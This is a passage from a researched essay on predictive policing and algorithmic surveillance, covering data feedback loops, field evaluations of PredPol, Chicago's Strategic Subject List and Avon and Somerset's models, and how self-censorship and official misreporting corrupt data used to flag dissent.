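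To apply the correction, an agency must know how likely it was to send officers to each area, and it must record whether officers discovered each incident or the public reported it. Every area also needs some chance of a visit, because reweighting cannot make up for data that officers never had a chance to collect. Ensign and colleagues met this condition by choosing each day's destination at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. A department that always patrols the top 20 boxes would have to add some random patrols elsewhere.

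The correction also assumes that a visit reveals the same share of the crime in every area. If officers in A stop twice as many people per visit as officers in B, A will still appear to have twice as much crime after the adjustment. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail when discovery and reporting do not follow the true crime rates. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds that the method is designed for systems trained on arrests and would not remove bias from other sources.

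Statistical audits can identify suspicious records without showing how to correct them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to compare an area's records with those of similar areas. An area with unusually few reports might have unreported crime, different recording practices or less crime, and the method does not estimate how much is missing from the records.

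### A whole city over 300 days

A model with two areas and one officer is much simpler than a real city. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in the city, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with conventional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where recorded crime is densest. They tested the conventional method with two maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on a longer history.

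Each method was run in eight scenarios, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without public reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers had a 75 per cent chance between them. In the scenarios with public reports, victims reported 40 per cent of crimes.

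Feedback affected the conventional maps as well as PredPol. On average PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, and in six it had the smallest racial gap in policing relative to crime. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. A city that compared the methods over a few months might therefore choose PredPol and regret it later, although 300 days were too few to show whether the ranking would change.

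Bias also grew less steadily than in the urn model. The racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while because new crime reports drew officers away from the group of neighbourhoods that started with the most police. Semsar and colleagues suspect that in such cases the gap would later have widened in the other direction.

When the Baltimore simulation used all crime records, PredPol's patrols mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton often received more police than their share of crime warranted. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted mainly towards Black neighbourhoods. This is good evidence that feedback does not always harm the same group, and that the choice of offence can matter as much as the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about which neighbourhoods Baltimore actually over-polices, because the simulation treats police records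 as a complete account of crime. If past policing had inflated the figures for Black neighbourhoods, the extra officers there would look justified. The simulation also applies one reporting rate to the whole city, which the Bogotá survey suggests is unrealistic.

Neither the Baltimore nor the Bogotá simulation accounts for patrols deterring crime. Akpinar and colleagues point out that patrols that deter crime would reduce the number of reports, and a model might then send the officers elsewhere. Field trials would be needed to measure how much crime such patrols prevent.

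### Applying the loop to dissent

Apart from riots and street protests, most dissent enters the records only because the state was looking for it. A security agency that looks for private criticism, banned religious practice or plans to petition therefore has the problem that PredPol tried to avoid by leaving out drug crime. In the urn model, this corresponds to a weight close to zero on independent reports. At that weight, the busier area ends up with 97 to 100 per cent of the attention, and a bad start takes practically forever to correct.

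In a hypothetical case, people in two towns criticise the government equally often, but the agency has 90 files on critics in the first town and 10 in the second because it used to have more informers in the first. If it divides its attention in proportion to its files, the first town's share will stay near 90 per cent, usually between 83 and 95 per cent. About nine in ten new cases will come from the first town, as the agency predicted, so an official who checked the forecasts against later records would find them very accurate.

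The same reasoning applies to groups, such as the users of an app or the relatives of detainees. The Zapya list in Xinjiang and Pasco's score both drew on earlier police action, so past police attention made future attention more likely. This becomes a feedback loop if the new attention produces new records, as a home visit or a checkpoint search almost always does.

This is an inference from a model of burglary-style patrols, and several of the model's assumptions may fail for political policing. The model treats true rates as fixed, but people who know they are being watched may say less, as the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) predicts. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which push a system further in one direction, from balancing loops, which resist change. If surveillance silenced the first town, new cases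 there would fall and the agency might shift its attention to the second, so the loop would be balancing. If surveillance angered people into protesting, the loop would be reinforcing, because the forecast would have helped cause what it predicted.

A fall in cases would be hard to interpret. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) explains that a state needs little repression when fear of it already deters activists, so visible repression is a poor measure of both the opposition and the pressure on it.

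The assumption that officers find cases at the true rate is also doubtful. Officers with an arrest quota to fill will find someone to arrest wherever their superiors send them. The discovery rate is then the same everywhere, regardless of how much opposition there is, and the urn behaves as it does with two identical areas. The starting data therefore determine where the attention goes, even if one of the towns has no dissidents.

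Detention can interrupt the loop for an individual, because someone in a camp no longer makes suspicious phone calls or journeys. The burglary model has no equivalent to this, since an area is still there after an arrest. But the loop can continue through the detainee's relatives, whom officials in Xinjiang also treated as suspects.

The urn model also has only one officer, so more time in one town means less in the other. A state with as much staff and equipment as the authorities had in Xinjiang could watch both towns closely. Its records would then depend less on where it had looked before, though they would still depend on what it counted as dissent.

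To correct its files as Ensign and colleagues suggest, an agency would have to treat informers' tips as discoveries rather than independent reports, estimate how closely it had watched each group, and place some people under surveillance at random, with no grounds for suspecting them. In the example of the two towns, it would also have to discard nine in ten files from the town it considered more hostile, because it had watched that town too closely.

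## What happened when police used the predictions

Only studies of police forces that received real predictions can show how often patrols prevent the crimes they were sent to look for, and what else officers do there. The most useful are of PredPol and Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's developers tested their software in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers patrolled the 20 boxes on each day's map when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers did not know who or what had chosen the boxes. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but these estimates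 were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, which the researchers attributed to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar under both kinds of map in two divisions, and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third. This ratio is an imperfect check because an officer who discovers an offence and makes an arrest adds one to both the arrests and the recorded crimes.

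Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Random assignment makes their basic comparison hard to fault, but the trial compared the software with human analysts who were also choosing hot spots. If both sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the arrest shares would match. The trial therefore suggests that PredPol did not worsen the existing pattern of arrests, but it could not show whether that pattern was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.

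The trial also left out most police contact with the public. Only 1.6 per cent of the department's roughly 1.5 million contacts in a typical year are arrests. Stops, searches and brief detentions could have increased in the boxes without affecting the results. Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely, because officers would also have had to make fewer arrests per stop, but they had too little data to rule it out. They also pooled arrests for every kind of offence, so fewer arrests for other offences could have hidden an increase in drug or traffic arrests of one group.

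The trial also did not test for runaway feedback. Each division used the algorithm's forecasts on some days and the analysts' on others, so records from both presumably went into the same database, and any distortion would have affected both. The software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues think "pessimism may be warranted" about models that use arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

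### Crimes that patrols prevent and offences they find

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examines how telling officers to go to a box affects what happens there. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol gave patrols 24 boxes per district each shift. On 20 November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the software's daytime forecasts. Officers then received a new set of boxes, while PredPol kept calculating the old set without showing it to patrols.

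This gave Jabri a comparison group. Before the change, police patrolled the boxes the old formula chose, but afterwards they patrolled similar boxes chosen by that formula only where the new formula picked them too. Jabri adjusted for that overlap, each box's recent crime and its permanent characteristics.

| Recorded per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to patrols |
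|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | down 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | up 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | up 0.8 (only marginally significant) |

Serious crime fell by about 30 per cent. Offenders did not just move next door, because crime also fell when Jabri counted the eight surrounding boxes. The absolute reduction is small. With 24 boxes per district, it amounts to one serious crime prevented per district about every two weeks of day shifts. A second method, which compared boxes just above and below the cut-off for the list, gave a larger reduction of about 5 per 1,000.

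Jabri had no data on where officers went, but takes the increase in shots-fired calls as a sign that they did visit the boxes. Officers nearby may have heard gunfire and reported it, or residents may have been more willing to call when police were around. The traffic result is statistically weaker but is to be expected, since people rarely call the police to report a driver without a seat belt.

These opposite effects matter for feedback. When patrols prevent burglaries, they dampen the loop by reducing the recorded crime that drew them there. Suppose one box would have ten burglaries a year without patrols and its neighbour would have eight, and that patrols prevent three in ten. Officers start in the first box, which then records seven burglaries. The neighbour now has the higher count, with eight, so the software sends the officers there instead.

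Now suppose the software forecasts seat-belt offences, which are equally common in both boxes but are recorded only when an officer sees them. Officers record five in the patrolled box and none in its neighbour. Each further shift adds to the difference, as in the urn model.

In Jabri's jurisdiction, traffic stops could not feed the second kind of loop, because PredPol did not use traffic incidents as an input. It did use calls about shots fired, which went up. Serious crimes fell by about five times as much as those calls rose, so patrols probably lowered a box's score overall, though that depends on how the software weighted each type. If a force added traffic offences or drug possession to the inputs, that change alone could make patrols raise the score instead.

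Racial disparities in arrests grew too. Jabri measured changes in arrests relative to the number police would have made anyway. For robbery and aggravated assault, police arrested fewer white people in and around the boxes, but there was no proportional drop for Black people. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not, whereas Brantingham and colleagues' Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. Both results could be right if extra patrols widen the disparity however the locations are chosen.

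### Where PredPol sent patrols in 38 jurisdictions

The news site Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unprotected server, and in 2021 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, published an analysis of 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In at least 32 of the 38, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 27, they had a larger share of low-income households. One neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, or 19 a day. PredPol said the city had misused the software by setting up too many daily shifts.

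The Markup compared predictions with the demographics of each place, not with the amount of crime there, so its figures cannot show that PredPol exaggerated the crime in poor neighbourhoods. The company defended the predictions by saying that people in these places most needed protection. One of its founders had led a 2018 study estimating that, in Indianapolis, the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers had also found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

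That argument assumes that the predictions were accurate and that officers acted on them. In the 11 jurisdictions that released arrest data, the arrest rate in an area was about the same on days when PredPol predicted a crime there as on days when it didn't. Many officers may have ignored the maps, or following them may rarely have led to an arrest. Almost no department would release records showing which explanation was right.

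### An accidental hold-out group in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the exception because its police department bought the software and supplied it with data but, according to officials, never used it to direct patrols. The whole town therefore served as a hold-out group.

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded the 129 predictions where an officer had been in the predicted area, in case the officer had deterred a crime. It counted each remaining prediction as correct if someone later reported a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted area, during the predicted shift. It generously enlarged each area from 500 to 600 feet across, and each shift lasted over 11 hours.

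Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions, or less than half a per cent, were correct, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The success rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1 per cent for burglary. Geolitica did not respond to the findings. David Guarino, a police captain, said the department had wanted to reduce crime more effectively, but he did not know whether the software had helped.

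The low hit rate exaggerates the software's failure, however. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the predicted types over the period, just over one a day, while the software made 80 predictions a day. Even if each crime had fallen inside a different predicted box, only about 1.4 per cent of predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes the software predicted is a better measure, but it was also low, at 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking places at random. Neither measure counts unreported crimes.

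Jabri's results qualify the headline figure because patrols seem to have prevented some serious crime in boxes that rarely had any. Those boxes had about nine serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, so they were also free of serious crime more than 99 per cent of the time. PredPol asks officers to spend about six minutes an hour in a box, so an officer who finds nothing has lost little time. But patrols can harm people who happen to be there. As the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

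Police may also not need software to find these places. In a 2019 thesis, Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed experience helped them make similar predictions on their own. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

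### Chicago's list of 426 people

The Strategic Subject List began as a list of possible victims. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version for the Chicago Police Department on the idea that people whose associates have died violently are at greater risk themselves. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted the people arrested with them who later became homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with any of that person's co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more. The highest score, "500+", meant that a person's risk of being killed was at least 500 times the general public's.

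In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list, after commanders at headquarters revised the computer's selection. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first year for the RAND Corporation. The city had refused to assign people to the list at random, but some people with high scores were left off, partly because districts had different numbers of high scorers and partly because headquarters used its discretion. Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests, earlier police contact and risk score.

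The list was supposed to help police prevent shootings, but nobody told district commanders how to use it. In more than two-thirds of the performance presentations the researchers observed, the commander did not mention it. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on the list, by visiting them at home or speaking to them if they happened to see them.

People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. After the list appeared, Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month than expected from the long-term trend, but the drop had begun before the list existed. Saunders and colleagues found falls of the same size or larger when they analyzed the data as if the list had started several months earlier.

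People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as comparable people to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, and the published standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested four other outcomes and found no effect, which makes it somewhat more likely that this result is due to chance. The effect may be real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

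Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations for the additional arrests. Police attention might have provoked people on the list into violence, or the police might have become better at catching, or at least suspecting, them. The researchers favoured the second explanation. Listed people did have more recorded contact with officers, but that contact did not account for the additional arrests. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

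When police use a list this way, the resulting arrests can make it look accurate even if it isn't. Suppose that people on and off the list commit shootings at the same rate, but police solve 30 per cent of the shootings by listed people and 10 per cent of the others, because they check the list first. Listed people will then be arrested three times as often. An analyst who treats arrests as a measure of shootings will wrongly conclude that listed people are more dangerous, even if police arrested the right person every time.

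Searching the list for suspects may have affected how Chicago judged later versions. The institute reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. That would be remarkably precise for such a rare event. But if officers were still using the list to find suspects, some people could have been identified as offenders because they were on it. The figure combines these cases with victims, whose injuries did not depend on whom the police suspected.

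The list was originally meant to forecast homicide. Three of the 426 people on the first version (0.7 per cent) were killed within a year, about 233 times the rate for Chicagoans with no criminal record. But 405 people were killed in the city that year, and 402 of them were not on the list.

### From 426 names to nearly 400,000 scores

By July 2018 the department had scores for 399,412 people, equivalent to about one in seven Chicagoans. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that everyone arrested at least once in the four years before the calculation received a score for their risk of being shot, even if they had no history of violence and had been arrested only for a driving offence. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score, because the department had no identity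 number for victims.

Officers often saw outdated scores because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble since the last calculation kept their old scores, and people arrested for the first time during that period had none. Some records also showed criminal activity after the person's recorded date of death.

The model counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a case that prosecutors had dropped could still raise a person's score. Police could then use the score to help select people for a "custom notification", an official warning combined with an offer of social services. Someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

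Every sworn Chicago police officer could see the scores. From March 2015, officers also mentioned them in arrest reports, so anyone with access to those reports could see them too. Senior staff told the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the department had signed an agreement in July 2015 to share the scores with the county sheriff. Prosecutors and the mayor's office also received some of the scores. The inspector general found that the department did not monitor how anyone used them.

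Some of the people in charge did not know who was on the list. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed members. The commander's estimate included associates, a looser category, which might explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. An officer who believed the commander would have treated a score as evidence of gang membership, although for most people it reflected little more than a recent arrest.

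The evaluations came too late to correct these problems. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the department had evaluated versions two to five. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants.

### Avon and Somerset's risk scores

Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 British police forces that had used some form of crime prediction or risk profiling by February 2025. The most detailed recent evidence concerns Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding area. The force had built at least 23 models to predict burglars, missing people and victims of domestic abuse, among others. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a June 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and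 WIRED, Wilding and Burgess used records requests to obtain more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of these models.

Eticas, an auditing firm that reviewed the data for the reporters, concluded that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, a model for predicting burglars was right about fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged. The force said it had never deployed that model and the figures came from an automatic process nobody had switched off. If so, the figures are evidence of how hard burglars are to predict, not of harm to the people flagged.

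The force did use its Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. In audit data from July 2025, the app's model identified one in three of the people who went on to offend, and 75 per cent of its flags were correct. That precision is far above anything in Plainfield or Chicago, probably partly because the force scores only people it has linked to an offence in the past two years, and further offending is common in that group. The published figures also do not show how many of the new offences officers discovered because they were already watching the person, so it is difficult to know how much of the 75 per cent is due to the model's predictive ability.

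Two other models scored children in Bristol for their risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. At first they combined police data with council records, such as those on school absence and rent arrears. Gary Davies, who ran the council's side of the project, said most of the children with the highest scores were already known to social workers. The force later wanted one method for its whole area but could not get data from the other councils, so it rebuilt the models on police records alone. Staff then noticed that some recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than burglars, and that children they knew to be at risk were missing from the results.

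Police records were clearly a poor substitute here for information about the people concerned. Staff could spot the problem because they already knew many of the children. One worker described going through 30 names each time, emailing colleagues and checking the details, but this took so long that the worker "kind of stopped doing that". As in Xinjiang, the workload had weakened a human check.

The council told The Bristol Cable (2026) that the two models had been shut down in May 2023. Outside reviewers tried to test the models that year but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Davies said that any impact would have been minimal because his staff neither understood nor valued the scores. According to the force's website, Avon and Somerset Police regularly monitor each model and turn it off "as appropriate". But Wilding and Burgess found that neither the council nor the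 police had kept records of why they abandoned these two models.

### Applying the field evidence to political targets

At least one customer had already moved from predicting crime to predicting political activity. The files on PredPol's server included predictions of protests in Bahrain, a Gulf monarchy. The Markup left them out of its analysis, and there is no public evidence of how accurate they were or how anyone used them. But they do show that a place-based system built to predict burglary needs little adaptation to predict demonstrations.

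The crime reductions Jabri measured are a poor guide to the policing of dissent, because most dissent has no victim to report it. The traffic stops are a closer parallel. Whether a gathering counts as an unlawful assembly, or a trip to Beijing as "abnormal petitioning", depends heavily on the officer present, and more officers will probably record more of both. Jabri's traffic result was only marginally significant, so this inference rests more on the discretion officers have than on that estimate.

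Chicago police used their list as a pool of suspects, and political police seem likely to use lists of known critics the same way, probably in a worse form. When an anonymous leaflet appears, the list is an obvious place to start looking for the author, and each author police find there will make it look more accurate. They may never find an author who was not on it. Chicago police at least had a shooting to investigate and a court to test the evidence. A political police force may need neither, because it can treat a critic's earlier opinions as proof.

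American officers could also ignore the predictions, and often did. Plainfield's police drove past the boxes only by coincidence, and most Chicago commanders had little to say about their list. Officials in Xinjiang had much less choice, because the police platform scored them on completing the tasks it assigned. Estimates from American cities may therefore understate how much a flag changes someone's life under a government that makes officials act on it.

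Stale scores, forgotten code and mistaken beliefs about who is on a list are ordinary administrative failures, and there is no obvious reason authoritarian agencies would avoid them. A richer agency might update its data more often, but it would still lack an inspector general to check a commander's figure of 95 per cent against the 16.3 per cent in the database.

Even in Britain, people can struggle to find out what a listing means. John Pegram leads a group in Bristol that monitors the police. At an anti-fascist protest in 2017, officers arrested him for striking one of them in the face, and a court convicted him of assault, although the officer conceded that the blow appeared to be an accident. When he asked in early 2024 how the force was using his data, it refused to say. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the Offender Management App, and in 2025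 it added that he had no risk score. Liberty, the parent organisation of one of the newsrooms that reported his case, supports his legal challenge. His conviction is enough to explain the entry, so the case is not evidence that the force lists its critics. But he still does not know what else the app holds about him, or whether officers see it when they stop him.

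## How fear and official incentives corrupt the data

Someone who cannot find out what the police hold on them, as John Pegram could not in Bristol, may become careful about anything the police might see. This caution creates a second feedback loop, in which people change what they say and do because of the surveillance, and the agency trains its next model on the changed behaviour. It differs from the loop that starts with patrols, where people behave as before but officers record only part of what happens.

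Suppose 1,000 people a month criticise a mayor online, using a phrase that a filter detects. Police question a few of them. The next month, 100 still use the phrase, 500 say nothing, 300 switch to a pun and 100 post praise instead. The filter now counts 90 per cent fewer critics, although nobody has changed their mind. If engineers retrain it on that month's posts and label the puns harmless and the praise loyal, it will become worse at detecting critics.

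The 500 silent people are censoring themselves. Because honesty is dangerous, the 100 who post praise are expressing loyalty they do not feel. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this preference falsification, a term they take from the economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Preference falsification probably damages the data more than silence does. An analyst may notice that someone has stopped posting, but insincere praise looks like real support.

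### How fear makes different people look alike

The model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* shows which differences between people disappear from the records. Each person would like to express some level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1. Their boldness, β, is how much they value speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ and imposes a fixed punishment, ψ, on anything above it that it notices. It notices more as its surveillance, ν, rises from 0 to 1, and more extreme acts are easier to notice. Someone whose views go beyond what the authority tolerates expresses them in full only if:

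δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

Otherwise they express exactly as much dissent as the authority tolerates. If the denominator of the fraction is zero or negative, nobody with that boldness speaks out. With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2 and a punishment of 1, raising surveillance from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.6. People who would like to express 0.25 and 0.55 then both express 0.2, so the authority cannot tell them apart, even though one is more than twice as discontented as the other.

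If the punishment grows with the offence, the people with the strongest views hold back, and those among them who are equally bold all stop at the same level of dissent. At the extreme, an authority that tolerates nothing, sees everything and threatens a harsh enough punishment can silence everyone without punishing anybody. Its files on what people say would then not help predict who would rebel if the threat weakened.

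### Experiments on self-censorship

In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to at least some self-censorship. Their reasons included avoiding deleted posts, suspended accounts and police summonses. The survey cannot show how much of this self-censorship is due to surveillance, and it misses anyone too cautious to admit censoring themselves.

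Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested whether reminding people of surveillance makes them withhold answers, in an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government might have access to their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read only the standard instructions. All were then asked three sensitive questions, about protest, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Western sanctions, and a harmless one about long working hours. The reminder raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. Most of the effect came from the question about whether protesting for political change is justified, which 28.6 per cent of the control group declined to answer.

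The assurance of privacy had no measurable effect. People may not have believed it, but the result still suggests that an authority cannot easily win back honest answers by promising confidentiality.

The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among the rest. Followers of foreign media were normally more willing to answer, so the reminder most affected the people who would otherwise have provided the most information. Karpa notes that the gap may also exist because the others already refused so often that a reminder could add little.

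The reminder did not make the remaining answers much more biased. Among people who answered the protest question, about 45 per cent in the control group and 44 per cent in the reminder group called protest justified. But the experiment counted refusals, so it could not detect people who answered and lied.

The effects also seem to be small in democracies. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks in 2023, choosing at random whether each article dealt with data collection. For example, people read about either new abortion bans in American states or women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Reading about surveillance lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also cut the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information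 on the topic by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23 per cent.

In early 2025, a list of words flagged by the US government became public. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compares economists at universities that rely heavily on federal money with other economists in the US and Britain. Those at the more dependent universities produced less content with the flagged words on gender, race and the environment. The estimates were similar when papers that acknowledged federal funding were excluded, which points to self-censorship more than to cancelled grants. A word list is one of the simplest flagging rules, and counting the listed words cannot show whether an economist dropped a subject or kept it and used different words.

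People can also fall silent for reasons other than fear of the state. The Chinese platform Weibo began displaying users' locations beside their posts and comments. For *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025), Leo Yang Yang and Yiqing Xu checked 165 accounts about every five minutes, because censors delete many sensitive posts within a day. Comments on local issues by people from other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. They fell mainly because other users replied by mocking or attacking commenters for where they came from. The location labels did not deter critics abroad. An analyst who saw only the drop in comments might conclude that people in other provinces had lost interest, or that the police had frightened them.

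### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship leaves gaps in the text that engineers use to train software. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The two sources produced very different associations between adjectives and ideas such as democracy and collective action. Software built on the embeddings can inherit those differences, even if its engineers have no political aim.

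*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how censored text from authoritarian states can affect AI built in democracies, and how uncensored text from democracies can help authoritarian states build tools of repression. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* uses the term "authoritarian data problem" more narrowly, to mean that the more repression there is, the less useful information the training data contain and the worse the software performs.

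Yang tested this on censorship in China. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the test used 10 million Weibo posts and a real Chinese social media company's model for scoring political sensitivity. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Yang found that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when censors need it most.

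Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, considers foreign data less useful to censors. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) points out that people inside China use homophones, puns and cultural references that seldom appear on Western platforms, and cites research in which outside data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts can be true if Twitter posts improve a censor's software, but less than uncensored domestic speech would. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible to avoid giving censors examples of coded language.

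Yang's result is good evidence that fear damages a censorship filter, which has to recognise sensitive sentences. It is weaker evidence about systems that flag people, because these can also use phone records, travel and family ties, and police may be satisfied with a list of people who know one another.

### What officials and vendors report

Officials can distort the data further before it reaches leaders. *Juking the Stats*, an article about economic figures under authoritarian rule, explains that leaders use statistics as a cheap way to monitor subordinates, who know this and so have a reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the argument to political control. Local officials in China must meet stability targets, which gives them a reason to head off petitions and hide incidents. When leaders demand vigilance instead, they may exaggerate threats to look loyal and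 hard-working.

Officials can face pressure to underreport or overreport unrest, so no single correction will fix the figures. Suppose two counties each have 100 protests a year. One reports 90, and the other, whose Party secretary hopes for promotion, reports 30. A model trained on these reports will rate the first county as three times as restive as the second. If Beijing then launches a campaign against hidden enemies and the second county reports 150, the model will show a fivefold increase in unrest there, although the public's behavior has not changed.

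Flagging software could even help local officials keep bad news from their superiors. Petitioners who reach Beijing give the central government evidence about the local officials they complain about. If an official used scores like those in Tianjin's Hikvision software to stop petitioners at the station, the city's record would improve and the central government would not receive their complaints.

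Vendors have their own reasons to overstate how reliable a system is, though Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a likely incentive rather than a documented case. A vendor can do this without lying by reporting high accuracy on last year's posts, which people wrote before they learned what the filter catches.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian connect these problems in their argument about the calibration dilemma, the choice between flagging innocent people and missing opponents. They add a second choice, how much to leave to the software. A government can let the software act on its flags automatically, which is fast but turns a small error rate into thousands of mistakes. If officers check each alert instead, a backlog builds and the government loses the speed that made the software attractive.

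More computing power would not solve this, in their view, because people adapt. They cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. When people learn that police watch for certain words or routes, they choose others, and they change their behaviour again after the government retrains the model.

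Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to produce "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens controls around sensitive moments, provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens the controls and tries to repair its image. They see signs of the underlying struggle in China's rules on algorithms. Since March 2022 the internet regulator has required major platforms to register details of recommendation systems that can influence public opinion, and to update the details when the systems change. But these rules apply to platforms, so they are poor evidence of how the police set thresholds in systems like Xinjiang's.

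The third part of the theory, the "panopticon bluff", is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. People who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves far beyond what it can monitor. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider the resulting calm fragile because people are hiding their real views (preference falsification), which misleads the ruler about how discontented they are. If people see the system fail, their fear may turn to anger.

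### Henan and the end of zero-Covid

Their main evidence comes from China's Covid controls. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could mean being confined to home. Some people received red codes by mistake, with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, during a scandal over rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Depositors still protested that July, and the protest ended in violence.

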